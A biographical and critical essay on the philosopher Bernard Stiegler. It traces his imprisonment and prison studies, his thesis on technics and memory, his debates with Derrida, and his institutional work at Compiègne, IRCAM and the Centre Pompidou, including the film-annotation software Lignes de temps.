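# Bernard Stiegler: from the study of philosophy in prison to the Centre Pompidou

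## Early life, prison and the discovery of philosophy

Bernard Stiegler (1952–2020) was a French philosopher of technology. He held that people become human through the things they make and use, from flint tools to computers, and that philosophers since Plato had treated this as marginal. He left school without finishing, worked at several trades, and began to study philosophy seriously at twenty-six, while in prison for armed robbery.

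### From Sarcelles to the bank robberies

Stiegler spent most of his childhood in Sarcelles, north of Paris, while the village quadrupled in size and became a satellite of the capital. His father was a self-taught television engineer. Gerald Moore, in Radical Philosophy's *Bernard Stiegler, 1952-2020*, describes him at sixteen as a hardline communist who dropped out of school around May 1968, the month of student revolt and mass strikes in France. Stiegler had been a Trotskyist before he joined the Communist Party, which he left in 1976.

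The party gave him much of the education he had missed at school. In a 2019 interview with Ballast, *Bernard Stiegler : « Le capitalisme conduit à une automatisation généralisée »*, he recalled that he had discovered the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss, the psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan and the critic Roland Barthes through the party's journal, *La Nouvelle Critique*, and that he had studied Ferdinand de Saussure's *Course in General Linguistics*. He had read a little Marx and knew Hegel only distantly, but he knew nothing of Edmund Husserl, the philosopher who would matter most to him in his cell.

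In his early twenties Stiegler worked in an office and as a labourer, then ran a farm in Lot-et-Garonne, in the south-west, where he raised goats. After drought ruined the farm, he took over a former brothel in Toulouse and turned it into a jazz bar. One of the regulars was Gérard Granel (1930–2000), professor of philosophy at the university of Toulouse-Le Mirail and a translator of Husserl and Martin Heidegger.

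The bar failed, and Stiegler turned to robbing banks. According to Moore, the police drove him out of business because he would not inform on gangsters selling heroin on the premises. Stiegler described the same police pressure to Ballast, but he mainly blamed the economic measures of the prime minister, Raymond Barre, which he said had ruined a healthy business. His first lawyer wanted him to plead a political motive for the robberies, but he refused, saying he was an ordinary offender who had needed the money.

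The police caught him at the fourth robbery, but the date is less certain. Bluemink, in *Bernard Stiegler (1952-2020)*, places the arrest in 1976 and gives the sentence as five years, while other accounts date the first robbery to 1976. Stiegler's own remarks fit the second version better. Barre became prime minister only at the end of August 1976, so for an arrest that year, the ruin of the bar and all four robberies would have to fit into about four months. A 1976 arrest would also leave a gap of a year or more before prison, which Stiegler said he entered four years after the French prison riots of 1974. Neither Bluemink nor Moore cites a court record, which would settle the matter.

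### Five years in Saint-Michel and Muret

Stiegler was imprisoned from 1978 to 1983, first in the Saint-Michel prison in Toulouse and then in the detention centre at nearby Muret. *The Sensational Event After-the-Event* (Zhang, 2025) dates his release to February 1983.

Stiegler wanted a cell to himself. According to Moore, he stayed on hunger strike until the prison gave him one, and the strike turned his teeth black. Stiegler told Ballast that he had managed to be alone from beginning to end, but that this had taken days in the punishment block, a hunger strike and a spell in the high-security wing. The two accounts do not quite agree, because he would not have needed a hunger strike to get a single cell if he had been alone from the start. Most likely he had to fight for it early on and later compressed the story. The detail matters because everything he later argued about prison depends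 on solitude.

Granel helped pay the lawyer's fees, suggested that Stiegler take a degree, and arranged his enrolment with the university and the prison administration. Stiegler studied by correspondence with Toulouse-Le Mirail, where Granel later supervised, at a distance, his first thesis, on Plato and Marx as thinkers of technology. Bluemink credits the well-stocked prison libraries of the period for Stiegler's access to books.

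Stiegler gives the fullest description of his routine in *Philosophising by Accident*, an English excerpt from a 2003 talk about these years. He recalls that he got up as soon as he woke, to escape early-morning daydreams, and read the poet Stéphane Mallarmé for about half an hour. He read to understand the text and did not try to memorise it. He then worked on philosophy in fixed stages. He catalogued what he had read, turned the catalogue into commentary, and developed the commentary into writing of his own. In the evening he read novels. He hardly spoke and avoided the exercise yard as far as he could. He came to dread visits even while he wanted them, because they broke a silence he had learned to love. He called this regime his *melete*, a Greek word for practice or exercise that he took from the Stoic Epictetus.

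### The argument of "How I Became a Philosopher"

Stiegler first told this story in public in 2003. According to Crogan's *Bernard Stiegler*, he was speaking in a lecture series at the Centre Pompidou in Paris that invited speakers to say why they became philosophers. The talk was published that year as a short book, *Passer à l'acte*, and in English in 2009 as "How I Became a Philosopher", the first half of *Acting Out*. The French title has two meanings. A *passage à l'acte* is the moment when someone goes from brooding about an act, often a violent one, to committing it, but the phrase also translates Aristotle's passage from potential to act, from being able to do something to doing it. Stiegler uses it for both the robbery and philosophy.

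Stiegler begins from Aristotle's *On the Soul*, which he came to through Hegel's lectures on the history of philosophy. Aristotle distinguishes the soul that only feeds and grows, the soul that perceives, and the soul that thinks. On Stiegler's reading, human beings can think but do so only now and then, and spend the rest of their lives perceiving and reacting. He therefore asks what conditions people need in order to use their capacity for thought.

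Stiegler took a lead from Aristotle's account of the senses, in which each sense works through a medium. We see through something transparent, for example, without seeing the transparent thing itself. The closer the medium is, the easier it is to overlook. Aristotle's example is an animal that lives in water and does not notice that one wet body is touching another. Stiegler asked whether thinking might also have a medium, so close that thinkers overlook it. At first he supposed that it was language. Later he broadened his answer to **technics**, by which he meant everything humans make and use, including language, taken as a condition of being human. Crogan explains why this category includes tools as well as books. A knapped flint preserves the gestures that shaped it, so someone who never met the maker can learn them, and in that sense every tool is a kind of memory. Writing and databases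 are tools that people have developed specifically for remembering.

Stiegler says that in his cell he was a fish out of water, cut off from the streets, jobs, objects and conversations that normally support a person's thinking. Because he had lost this medium, he could notice it, just as a fish can study water only from outside it. He prefers the image of a flying fish, which briefly leaves the water and can see it from above before dropping back.

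Stiegler took his method from Husserl, the founder of phenomenology, which describes experience as it appears to the person who has it. To do this, phenomenology suspends the everyday assumption that the world is simply there. Stiegler explained this suspension to Ballast with the old Chinese story of Zhuangzi, who dreamed that he was a butterfly and then wondered whether the butterfly was dreaming him. In the same way, one treats the world as if it might be a dream and looks at what is left. Stiegler thought that being in prison had forced on him the suspension that Husserl practised as an exercise at his desk.

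At this point he disagrees with Husserl. As Stiegler reads him, Husserl concludes that a pure consciousness remains once the world is set aside, and that this consciousness makes a world possible. Stiegler says he found no such consciousness. He had expected his inner life to stand out by itself once the outer world was gone, but it began to fall apart into remembered scenes, phrases and things left over from outside. Every day he had to put a world together again with the books he read and the pages he wrote. He says he would have gone mad without them.

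Stiegler later extended a distinction of Husserl's to explain what the books were doing. When someone listens to a melody, the note that has just sounded lingers in the hearing of the next one. Otherwise the listener would hear only separate sounds. Husserl called this primary retention. Recalling the tune the next morning is secondary retention. Stiegler added **tertiary retention**, memory held in an object, such as the score or a recording. The three affect one another. Ross (2023), in *Too Soon / Too Late*, gives the illustration that Stiegler often used. When someone plays the same record twice, the second hearing differs from the first, though the grooves are identical, because the listener's memory has changed in between and memory selects what he hears. Only a recording can make this plain, because only a recording repeats exactly. By Bluemink's account, Stiegler had noticed the same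 thing with his notes in prison. When he went back to a page, he understood it differently because the previous day's reading had altered the memories he brought to it.

Stiegler's last step is directed against Plato. In the *Meno*, Socrates faces the puzzle that a person who does not know what he is looking for cannot recognise it when he finds it, while a person who does know has no need to look. Socrates replies that the soul once knew and has forgotten, so learning is recollection, in Greek **anamnesis**. In the later *Phaedrus*, Plato contrasts this living recollection with **hypomnesis**, memory that relies on an external support such as a written page, and warns that writing will make people forgetful. Stiegler keeps both terms but denies that they are opposed. His recollection in the cell had been real, and it had come about through books and paper. He points out that the slave in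 the *Meno* recollects a truth of geometry with the help of a drawn figure. He concludes that external memory makes recollection possible. He finds the same idea in the older Greek myth of Epimetheus, on which he later built his doctoral thesis.

Stiegler's five years in a cell are good evidence that a man deprived of company and occupation may need reading and writing to stay sane. They are weaker evidence for the general thesis, which is a much stronger claim, because he always had external memory in the form of his books. He could not observe what happens to a mind without them, so his remark about madness is a guess about a situation he avoided. A follower of Plato could also accept the role of the drawing in the *Meno* but answer that it merely prompts the slave, and that the recognition is still his own.

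Husserl's late essay on the origin of geometry gives Stiegler better support. Husserl argued that geometry has a history because written proofs let later readers rework the reasoning and see for themselves that it holds. No one could rediscover it all in a single lifetime. This argument does not depend on anyone's experience of prison, but it concerns a science handed down over centuries. To extend it to all recollection, Stiegler needs his broad sense of technics, in which a flint or a spoken word also counts as memory.

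### The account as evidence

Stiegler kept quiet about his imprisonment for most of the twenty years between his release from prison and the talk. He thought the story was bound to cause a sensation that would not do it justice. Zhang records that in 2002, at the start of a series of radio interviews with the philosopher Élie During, Stiegler still refused to discuss prison, and changed his mind only as the conversations went on. Others have mostly had to take his word for what happened in the cell. The short biography in University of Chicago Press' *Bernard Stiegler* states the prosecution and the dates as fact, but attributes the awakening to philosophy to "his autobiographical account".

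In the talk, Stiegler uses terms that he did not yet have in prison. He admits that he coined "tertiary retention" much later. He also describes himself in the cell as exploring his "pre-individual" milieu, a term from the philosopher Gilbert Simondon, whom Zhang establishes he did not read until 1986, three years after his release. These later terms don't mean that he invented the experience, but they make it impossible to tell from the talk how much of the theory he had worked out by 1983. He told Ballast that he began by practising phenomenology in a wild, untaught way and became methodical only after Granel had enrolled him, which suggests that reading and experience shaped each other from early on.

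He was also better prepared than the talk implies. In it he says that his question about the medium of thought led him to read Saussure, but he had already studied Saussure through the Communist Party. In 2019 he listed other advantages: a mother and an elder brother who supported him, a love of literature, a political training that had taught him to speak and to organise, and a prison system that had loosened its discipline after the riots of 1974. Most prisoners, he said, could not read and write well enough to do what he did, and by 2019 the conditions that had allowed it had practically disappeared.

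These admissions weaken the more morally uplifting readings of the story. *La notion de soin dans l’œuvre de Bernard Stiegler* (Barrier, 2021) treats the years of "deviance" as an original ordeal that trained Stiegler for a mission of care. The criminologist Rod Earle, who belongs to a group of scholars with personal experience of imprisonment, finished the essay convinced that it belongs on every prison philosophy course. Stiegler told Ballast that his praise of prison embarrassed him because it was so easy to misread.

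Stiegler openly presented an accident as a vocation. He says in the talk that a philosophical calling can be recognised only afterwards, and that he had spent the twenty years since his release making his mistake into something necessary. The idea comes from Gilles Deleuze's *The Logic of Sense*. According to a later book by Stiegler, which Zhang cites, he read it in Saint-Michel in 1979 and found in it the case of Joë Bousquet, who became a writer after a bullet confined him to bed for life. Deleuze's lesson was that a person cannot undo such an event but can become its "quasi-cause" by living so that the injury becomes the beginning of something. If the date is right, Stiegler was already interpreting his imprisonment this way while he was serving it, long before the talk.

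Stiegler gave a different account in a 2005 lecture, "Le temps de la prison" ("Jail Time"), to an audience concerned with the place of culture in prisons. Ross, who translated many of his books, was struck by a theme almost absent from the first version. Stiegler says in this lecture that the lack of a sexual life, above all, drives a long-term prisoner to study, and that he must turn this lack into some other passion if he is not to sink. This Freudian account is compatible with the one about Aristotle's fish, but they explain differently why a prisoner starts to read philosophy, and Stiegler chose between them according to his audience.

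Stiegler could not have declined to join Michel Foucault's Groupe d'information sur les prisons on his release in 1983, as Moore claims, because the group had dissolved about a decade earlier. Brich (2008), in *The Groupe d'information sur les prisons*, dates its foundation to 1971, and its publications, which Viewpoint Magazine lists, run from February 1971 to January 1973. Moore's term "reform movement" is also imprecise, since by Brich's account the group had no reform programme and wanted prisoners to speak for themselves. Stiegler may have turned down a later approach from people around Foucault, who lived until 1984, but Moore mentions none. The hunger strike and the punishment block hardly fit Moore's description of him as a "pliant prisoner" either. When Ballast asked whether he accepted imprisonment as such, Stiegler said that of course he was against it, and that he had no interest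 in striking the pose.

Granel's part in the story is better supported, though none of these accounts is his own. Moore and Hui (2020), in *In Memory of Bernard*, both describe him as the teacher who guided Stiegler's studies in prison, and both connect him with the image of a spiral that occupied Stiegler there. Only Hui, a former doctoral student, mentions a text about the spiral. Stiegler had told him several times about the experience behind it. In Hui's account, Stiegler wrote some pages about a spiral after what he called a psychedelic experience in his cell. Stiegler could not understand the pages and showed them to Granel, who told him that this was going to be his philosophy. Moore quotes a similar remark by Granel, in French, about the spiral itself. Hui says that he never read the text and knew of it from Stiegler, so his report shows that Stiegler told the story consistently but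 cannot independently confirm it.

Stiegler did publish the idea itself in 1995, in an essay with several diagrams of spirals depicting what he called the "idiotext". Ross quotes his definition of it as "a memory that is written at the same time that it is read". Whatever happens to a person calls up some of his memories, and recalling them changes them, so the next event acts on a slightly different memory. Stiegler drew a spiral rather than a circle because this process repeats without ever returning to the same point. Moore instead interprets the spiral as a tool and its user remaking each other in turn. Hui reports that Stiegler included the prison pages in his doctoral thesis, which could therefore show which reading is closer to them. One of the examiners, the philosopher Jean-Luc Marion, wanted to publish the pages separately, but Stiegler refused.

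## The doctorate under Derrida and the university post at Compiègne

Stiegler left prison in February 1983 without a doctorate or a job in philosophy. Ten years later he had a university post and had defended a thesis under Jacques Derrida (1930–2004). Derrida was known for deconstruction, a way of reading that shows how a text depends on things its author treats as secondary. Moore credits Granel with steering Stiegler towards Derrida and the École des hautes études en sciences sociales (EHESS), a graduate school in Paris.

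### The Collège and "Mémoires du futur"

In 1983 Derrida and three colleagues had founded the Collège international de philosophie in Paris with government money. Applicants to direct research there needed no diplomas, and anyone could attend its seminars for free. According to Zhang, Stiegler obtained a six-year post there, which gave him an audience and a way back into society. He led a seminar every two weeks, which in the first year covered the "change of epoch" and the "end of the Book".

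Accounts differ on who recruited him. In *A Rational Theory of Miracles*, an interview with Ben Roberts and two other academics published in 2012, Stiegler said Derrida had asked him to lead the seminar. Zhang names Jean-François Lyotard (1924–1998), the philosopher of the "postmodern condition", who was then president of the Collège, and cites the opening pages of Stiegler's first book. Both accounts may be right, if Derrida suggested him and Lyotard made the appointment.

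Hui also calls Stiegler a master's student of Lyotard, but neither Zhang nor Moore mentions such a degree. In the 2012 interview, Stiegler describes Lyotard as a close friend whose work he had read a great deal. French students normally took an intermediate diploma before a doctorate, so Lyotard could have supervised Stiegler's, but only a university record would confirm whether he did. Hui wrote within days of Stiegler's death and may have mistaken Lyotard's patronage for supervision.

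In 1986 François Laruelle, who like Stiegler directed a seminar at the Collège, asked him over a drink what he was working on. Stiegler said he wanted to explain how a singular being forms out of memories, without starting from a ready-made "subject". Laruelle told him that this was Simondon's theory. Stiegler read Simondon and at first thought there was nothing left for him to do. Then he adopted Simondon's term "individuation", the process through which an individual takes shape. But he objected that Simondon had kept the formation of minds apart from the formation of machines, and set out to join the two.

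Thierry Gaudin, who ran a forecasting centre at the Ministry of Research, attended the seminar and commissioned a study of the philosophical questions raised by new information technologies. Stiegler presented his reports in 1985 to a committee that included Derrida, Lyotard and the film director Jean-Luc Godard. In "Technology and Media", a paper from the same year, he called linear writing the first "new technology". As Zhang explains his reasoning, a written record lets people who were not present return to an event and work out later what it meant, by reading and arguing over it. Broadcasting and computing almost eliminate that delay, so audiences react before anyone has had time to interpret the event. Stiegler wanted people to invent ways of reading and writing with the new media rather than reject them.

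The Centre Pompidou commissioned him to turn the reports into an exhibition about what libraries might become, "Mémoires du futur: bibliothèques et technologies", which opened in October 1987. Michel Melot, head of the public library in the same building, oversaw Stiegler's work at the request of Jacques Attali, an adviser to President François Mitterrand. In July 1988 Mitterrand announced a "very large library of an entirely new kind", and Zhang writes that the exhibition partly inspired the idea. Attali's part in both projects makes this plausible, but the evidence comes from Stiegler's own recollections. Melot then asked Stiegler to write the section on "reading stations" for the official report on the new library.

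### Compiègne and the reading station

The exhibition also led to a university job. According to the Université de Technologie de Compiègne (UTC), an engineering university north of Paris, Liliane Vézier noticed Stiegler in 1988 as the exhibition's designer. She directed the university's department of technology and human sciences, and was recruiting temporary staff so energetically that his lack of a doctorate was no obstacle. Zhang cites Stiegler's own account, in which the philosopher Patrice Vermeren recommended him. The two accounts are compatible, since Vézier could have both seen the exhibition and heard from Vermeren.

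When he arrived in 1989, Stiegler argued that philosophers should take part in innovation. In his view, tools help to form the people who use them, so philosophers need to be involved while the design can still change, rather than assess the tools after the engineers have finished. Véronique Havelange was already running a seminar on philosophy and cognitive science. Charles Lenay, who knew Stiegler from his arrival, links Stiegler's argument to the seminar's new name, PHITECO, for philosophy, technology and cognition.

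The university's COSTECH laboratory, which studies knowledge, organisations and technical systems, dates from 1993. Its researchers describe technology as "anthropologically constitutive", their term for Stiegler's view of technics. Vincenzo Raimondi, a researcher there, calls this idea the laboratory's DNA. In paying tribute to Stiegler after his death, Raimondi and Lenay both say that his ideas shaped the laboratory's research, but neither says that he founded it.

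Stiegler meanwhile practised what he recommended by testing a machine he had helped to propose. The computer-assisted reading station, or PLAO from its French initials, was to be a workplace for scholars in the new library. Dumas Primbault (2025), in *Du Poste de Lecture Assistée par Ordinateur (P.L.A.O.) au schéma numérique*, describes how the planners chose nine "great readers" from fields such as history, translation studies and mathematics, trained them on existing software and asked them to report on how they used it. Stiegler chaired the working group and was one of the nine.

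In his 1990 report, Stiegler divided his own reading into six operations: annotation, commentary, extraction, search, correlation and documentation. These closely resemble the staged routine of reading and commentary that he later said he had followed in prison. The report supports that account somewhat because it predates his talk about prison by thirteen years, but it shows only how he worked in 1990.

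Coyac's *La lecture assistée par ordinateur* set out in 1992 what the finished station was to do. Readers would sit in individual booths, browse the catalogue and download digitised books into a personal collection, to which they could add their own documents with a scanner. They could underline passages and write notes beside them, then search and sort the notes like any other text. They could place two translations side by side and link the matching passages, with a label and a comment on each link. The software would also record the headings they filed things under. When they reused a term, it would alert them and show where they had used it before.

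Some librarians took this lightly. *Frissons fin de siècle ou Le lectron actif* (1990), a notice in their professional journal, said a mock farewell to the weight of a book in the hand and the smell of new paper.

The planners hoped for about 300 stations. Researchers tested two trial versions in 1992, but the library later abandoned the project. As the internet arrived, it turned to Gallica, its online collection. Dumas Primbault describes this as a change from digitising what scholars do with books to digitising the books. According to *La Bibliothèque de Michel Foucault*, the library had nevertheless digitised 90,000 documents, nearly 28 million pages, and was storing them until its internal network was ready in 1998.

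The historian Gaëlle Béquet, whom Dumas Primbault cites, argues that the project favoured scholarly reading over the aim of bringing new readers into the library. The criticism is fair, since the planners designed the booths for researchers and modelled the software on the habits of nine of them. Stiegler later returned to annotation software at the Centre Pompidou, this time intending it for a wider public.

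### *The Fault of Epimetheus*

Stiegler was writing his doctoral thesis while he worked on the library. He defended it at the EHESS in 1993 and published it the following year as *Technics and Time, 1: The Fault of Epimetheus*.

The title comes from a myth in Plato's *Protagoras*. The gods told two brothers, Prometheus and Epimetheus, to equip the mortal creatures, and Epimetheus asked to do the job alone. He gave some animals strength, others speed, and others wings, hooves or fur, so that each species could survive. When he came to human beings, he had nothing left. Prometheus tried to repair the mistake by stealing fire and craft skills from the gods. People could now feed and shelter themselves, but they fought whenever they gathered, so Zeus sent Hermes to give them a sense of shame and justice.

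Stiegler used the whole story. The name Prometheus suggests foresight and Epimetheus hindsight, and in his reading people plan ahead but understand what they have done only afterwards. Shame and justice have no fixed meaning in this reading, so people have to keep interpreting them, which is the work of politics. From the forgotten gift he took the phrase *défaut d'origine* ("default of origin"), in which *défaut* can mean a lack or a flaw. In a later note, which Zhang quotes, he dated this reading of the myth to 1983. If his memory was right, he had the central image of the thesis by the year of his release.

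The argument begins with humans' lack of a fixed nature. Other animals' bodies equip them for their way of life, but humans must make the qualities they live by. *Mémoire, technique et économie*, a short text from Stiegler's time as a lecturer at Compiègne, presents this as a fact of evolution. Walking upright freed the hands of early human ancestors, who used them to make things as well as grasp them.

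Tools then let people keep something that genes cannot. Genes carry the inheritance of a species, but they do not record what an animal learns during its lifetime, so most of that is lost when it dies. A knapped flint preserves what its maker learned. Stiegler called this accumulation of individual experience in objects "epiphylogenesis", combining "epigenetic", his term for what an individual acquires in life, with "phylogenesis", the evolution of a species. He later described these objects as tertiary retention. The contrast with animals is too sharp, since chimpanzees pass on ways of cracking nuts with stones. It works better as a claim about scale, because no other species builds on so large a store of things left by the dead.

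The third step concerns the order in which tools and minds appeared. The prehistorian André Leroi-Gourhan (1911–1986) had described human evolution as "exteriorisation", in which people transferred functions of body and memory to things outside them. Stiegler adopted the idea but saw a problem with it. The word implies that people first had an inner life and then moved parts of it outside, but if tools helped to produce that inner life, there was nothing yet to move. He thought Leroi-Gourhan had avoided this problem only by assuming a second origin, at which a merely technical intelligence became creative.

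Stiegler answered that neither came first. People shape flints, and working with flints shapes the hands and brains of those who make the next ones. He called the user the "who" and the tool the "what". Gérard (2021), in *L'héritage à venir*, quotes Stiegler's conclusion that the "what" invents the "who" as much as the "who" invents it. The first part of the book is titled "The Invention of the Human", a deliberately ambiguous phrase in which humans can be either the inventors or the invention.

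Stiegler brought time into the argument through Heidegger, who held that people inherit a past they did not live through and have to take it up as their own. Stiegler argued that people reach this past through objects such as books, buildings and tools, and he faulted Heidegger for overlooking their role.

### The disagreement with Derrida

Stiegler took his solution to the puzzle of tool and user from Derrida, who disagreed with how Stiegler used it. In *Of Grammatology* (1967), Derrida had argued that philosophers treat writing as a mere copy of speech, although speech depends on the same features as writing. A spoken word, for example, works only because other people can repeat it when the speaker has gone. Derrida called this condition "arche-writing" and said that every sign carries a "trace" of what is absent. He coined "différance", from a French verb that means both to differ and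 to defer, for a process in which each term depends on others and none comes first. Stiegler applied this idea to the relation between the "who" and the "what".

Derrida and Stiegler differed over how far these ideas reach. Derrida traced a single history from genetic inscription in the amoeba to alphabetic writing and beyond. Stiegler thought this blurred the most important change, when experience began to accumulate outside the body. He accused Derrida of "indecision" for using différance to mean the whole history of life in one place and a link between the living and the non-living in another. Stiegler believed this link had begun with tools.

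Derrida was more cautious than Stiegler about treating the use of tools as a kind of writing. Moore reports, without citing a text, that Derrida doubted whether a driver could "read" and "write" a car, or a musician an instrument, as an author does a book. Stiegler argued that technical objects transform their users' bodies. Practice does change a violinist's hands and ear, but the violin does not record what she played the way a page records what an author wrote. Stiegler could reply that the violin's shape preserves what generations of makers and players learned. That would make the violin a record of a craft, which is "writing" in a looser sense than the one Derrida was questioning.

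Stiegler also wanted a history of recording techniques, whereas Derrida had offered a general logic. In the second volume of *Technics and Time* (1996), he singled out alphabetic writing because a reader who knows the code can follow a text without knowing its circumstances, while a pictographic tablet is obscure without that context.

The two men discussed some of this in filmed interviews, in which Stiegler questions Derrida about television and recorded images. The interviews make up most of *Echographies of Television*, which they published together in 1996. Crogan notes that the book also contains "The Discrete Image", Stiegler's essay on the change from analogue to digital pictures. In one exchange Derrida says that whatever makes things intelligible cannot itself be intelligible, so a machine is "in essence, not intelligible". Stiegler objects that technics takes part in constructing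 sense, and Derrida repeats his point. Richard Beardsworth, who co-translated Stiegler's thesis into English, found these answers disappointing because he thought Derrida was repeating familiar propositions to someone asking about history.

Roberts, in *Stiegler Reading Derrida* (2005), puts the blame on Stiegler. If technics makes all theory possible, he asks, how can Stiegler have a theory of technics? In the terms of the myth, if everyone has forgotten Epimetheus, how did Stiegler remember him? Geoffrey Bennington had made a related complaint in 1996, that Stiegler treats claims about the conditions of all knowledge and ordinary facts about tools as though they were on the same level.

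Roberts also denies that Derrida was undecided. Stiegler assumes that "non-living" means inorganic matter such as flint, so he dates the link between the living and the non-living to the first tools. But DNA already ties every organism to dead ancestors. On Roberts's reading, Derrida was consistent, and Stiegler has restored the opposition between nature and culture that Derrida was trying to undo.

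No direct reply by Stiegler to this article has come to light, but he came closest in the 2012 interview, in which Roberts was one of the questioners. Stiegler said there that arche-writing had always slightly embarrassed him. A writing that is not actual writing reminded him of Plato's soul, which remembers a life before this one. He preferred Leroi-Gourhan because the prehistorian's facts raised philosophical questions by themselves. This explains to Bennington and Roberts why he would not separate the two levels, but it does not answer the point about DNA. Among Stiegler's defenders, Crogan lists Ian James, who upholds the rigour of Stiegler's combination of Derrida, Heidegger and Leroi-Gourhan, and Ross, who sees his work as a renewal of deconstruction. Beardsworth, by contrast, came to think that Stiegler had not taken biological life into account.

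Roberts makes the stronger case about what Derrida meant. His objection to a theory of technics is weaker, because people study eyesight by looking and memory by remembering, and at most this makes their knowledge incomplete. Stiegler could also concede the point about DNA without losing much of his thesis. Genes do connect the living with the dead, but unlike genes, a flint can pass on what a toolmaker learned in her lifetime.

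## Posts at INA, IRCAM and the Centre Pompidou

From 1996 Stiegler held senior posts at three French cultural institutions, where he could work with engineers. Raimondi and Levillain (2021) think his ideas spread beyond philosophy partly because he used these posts to connect theory with practice.

### Deputy at INA, director at IRCAM

He went first to INA, the French public archive of radio and television. Luma's *The Flood of Rights* (2019), a notice from an arts foundation, dates the post to 1996 and calls him deputy director general. Ars Industrialis, the association he later co-founded, gives the same title without a date. Hui gives him the higher title of acting director, and some reference works call him director general. Stiegler himself, speaking to Ballarini-Santonocito and Serres in *Entretien avec... Bernard Stiegler* (2009), referred to the time when he "was director of INA".

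The best evidence for Stiegler's title is the biography that IRCAM published in 2002, while he was its director, since an institution has little reason to understate its own director's career. It gives "Assistant Director General", evidently another translation of the French *directeur général adjoint*, and IRCAM's page for 2003 repeats it. Hui's "acting" is probably a mistake for *adjoint*, which means deputy. The biographies also differ over COSTECH, the Compiègne laboratory. Luma and a notice from the CCCB, a centre for contemporary culture in Barcelona, say that Stiegler founded it, whereas IRCAM says only that he directed it.

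Little is on record about his work at INA. He told Ballarini-Santonocito and Serres that he had agreed with the education ministry to design training in audiovisual media. By 2009 he thought such courses were worth having but compared them to a plaster on a wooden leg. He argued that pupils would learn little from analysing news bulletins, however many, if nobody had shown them how broadcasting had changed their society. He proposed refusing the *agrégation*, the competitive examination for teachers, to anyone who had not studied the instruments of their subject, such as the telescope in physics or film in recent history. He admitted that this might look utopian.

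In the same interview he explained what digital technology changes for a viewer. He used the word "grammatisation" for the process of breaking a continuous flow into separate units that people can reproduce. He took the term from the linguist Sylvain Auroux and broadened it. The alphabet does this to speech with about thirty signs. Analogue television does it to pictures, but only inside the equipment, so viewers see an unbroken stream, as if looking out of a window. Digital equipment lets viewers act on some of the units. His later film software depends on this difference.

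According to Hui, the composer Pierre Boulez invited Stiegler to IRCAM. Boulez had run the institute from its opening in 1977 until 1992, when he became its honorary director. According to Monoskop, an online reference work on the arts, Stiegler succeeded Laurent Bayle in 2002, while Luma gives 2001. An appointment in late 2001 that took effect the following year would explain both dates. Frank Madlener replaced Stiegler on 1 January 2006.

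IRCAM researches music and acoustics, but several of its projects in these years focused on listeners. In 2002 Vincent Puig, its director of industrial relations, launched Résonances, an international convention on music technology, and a studio to design tools for "guided listening". CCCB's *Vincent Puig* credits both to Puig, so it is uncertain what Stiegler contributed beyond being in charge. At the 2003 convention Stiegler took part in sessions on software for analysing music and on access to recorded heritage. He also wrote the opening article, on the digitisation of sound, for *Musique et son* (2002), an issue of the culture ministry's research journal, Culture et Recherche.

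According to the Centre Pompidou's press kit *Création de l'association Institut de recherche et d'innovation* (2009), IRCAM developed *écoutes signées*, or "signed listenings", on Stiegler's initiative. Their successor in film, the "signed look", set out how a particular person saw a film, and the signed listening presumably did the same for how someone heard a piece of music.

According to the press kit, a musical ear forms through movements of the hand and eye that an instrument and a score coordinate, and a painter's eye forms through work with the hands. By this reasoning, people who only play records miss part of the training, which is why the project took an interest in listeners and Stiegler wanted to give them something to do with what they heard.

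### A research institute inside an arts centre

On 1 January 2006 Stiegler became director of the Centre Pompidou's department of cultural development, which ran the centre's talks, debates, film seasons and live performances. In April he added a research service, the Institut de recherche et d'innovation (IRI), and Puig came from IRCAM to head it. Coursives' *Institut de recherche et d'innovation* (2006), an interview in the centre's staff journal that July, presents Stiegler as head of the department and the institute as a new service within it, so Hui's obituary is wrong to say that he founded IRI after leaving the department.

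Stiegler told Coursives that he had modelled IRI partly on IRCAM. IRI would have a four-year research programme and take in about thirty residents and advisers for four months to four years. Artists, engineers, philosophers and scientists would work together on prototypes, in partnership with laboratories and companies. The institute came fairly close to this size. In 2009 the press kit listed 22 resident researchers and advisers since the previous August, besides a staff of about ten.

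He gave the institute one subject, which he called "the address to the public". He wanted to know how the people who walk past a painting in a museum become a public, and what part technical devices play in that. He traced the difficulty of addressing the public to the nineteenth century, when industry divided up labour and knowledge split into specialisms that outsiders could no longer follow. Culture meanwhile became a major part of the economy, and the same history produced what the philosopher Theodor Adorno in 1944 called the culture industry. Stiegler also wanted to return to Immanuel Kant's question of how people judge works of art, but unlike Kant, he thought the ability to judge had a history and depended on institutions, laws and equipment.

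Stiegler's alternative to the consumer of culture was the amateur. He used the word in its old sense of someone who loves works, and added that amateurs cultivate this love through their own practices. He said the first amateur is the artist. One of IRI's seminars traced the amateur back to the royal academy of painting, where "amateur" was an official status. Later, as the arts became professional, people began to look down on amateurs as failed or lesser professionals, and the culture industries offered everyone else the role of consumer.

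Stiegler thought the amateur was coming back, and in 2006 he pointed to blogs, podcasts and sampling, in which the people who receive works also send something on. Film clubs had once given cinema-goers a place to cultivate their taste, and he believed that cultural institutions should now invent equivalents. He made a similar case on regional television in January 2007, describing his aim as a lasting relationship with works (INA, *Bernard Stiegler at the Institute for Research and Innovation*, 2007).

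Amateurs and consumers are harder to tell apart than this suggests. Stiegler's own example of a modern amateur, borrowed from the sociologist Antoine Hennion, is the record collector, who buys a great deal. The collector must therefore differ from the consumer in what he does with the records, above all in the attention he gives them. Companies were building user profiles to predict what a person would want next, and Stiegler argued in the 2009 press kit that these profiles replace attention with an automatic process. He wanted technologies that would intensify people's attention.

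### The film software Lignes de temps

The institute's main attempt at such a technology was Lignes de temps ("timelines"), a program for annotating films. Development began in September 2006. Critics, film-makers and historians, among them Alain Bergala, Jean-Louis Comolli and Sylvie Lindeperg, met the engineers every month to work out what the program should do.

Lignes de temps borrows its display from film-editing software. Viewers see the whole film at once as a horizontal band divided at each cut, and they can click on any segment to play that shot, whereas a cinema audience has to watch the film in the order and at the speed in which it runs. Parallel bands may each show a different feature, such as the scale of each shot, the camera movements, or the moments when characters enter or leave the frame.

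Users then add their own bands by marking an instant or selecting a stretch of film and attaching a written note, keywords, a picture, a link or a spoken comment. The press kit calls the ready-made bands objective, because they record what is in the film, and the users' bands subjective, because they record a viewer's encounter with it. For instance, a user might mark every point where an important event seems to be happening off screen, which a list of cuts could not show.

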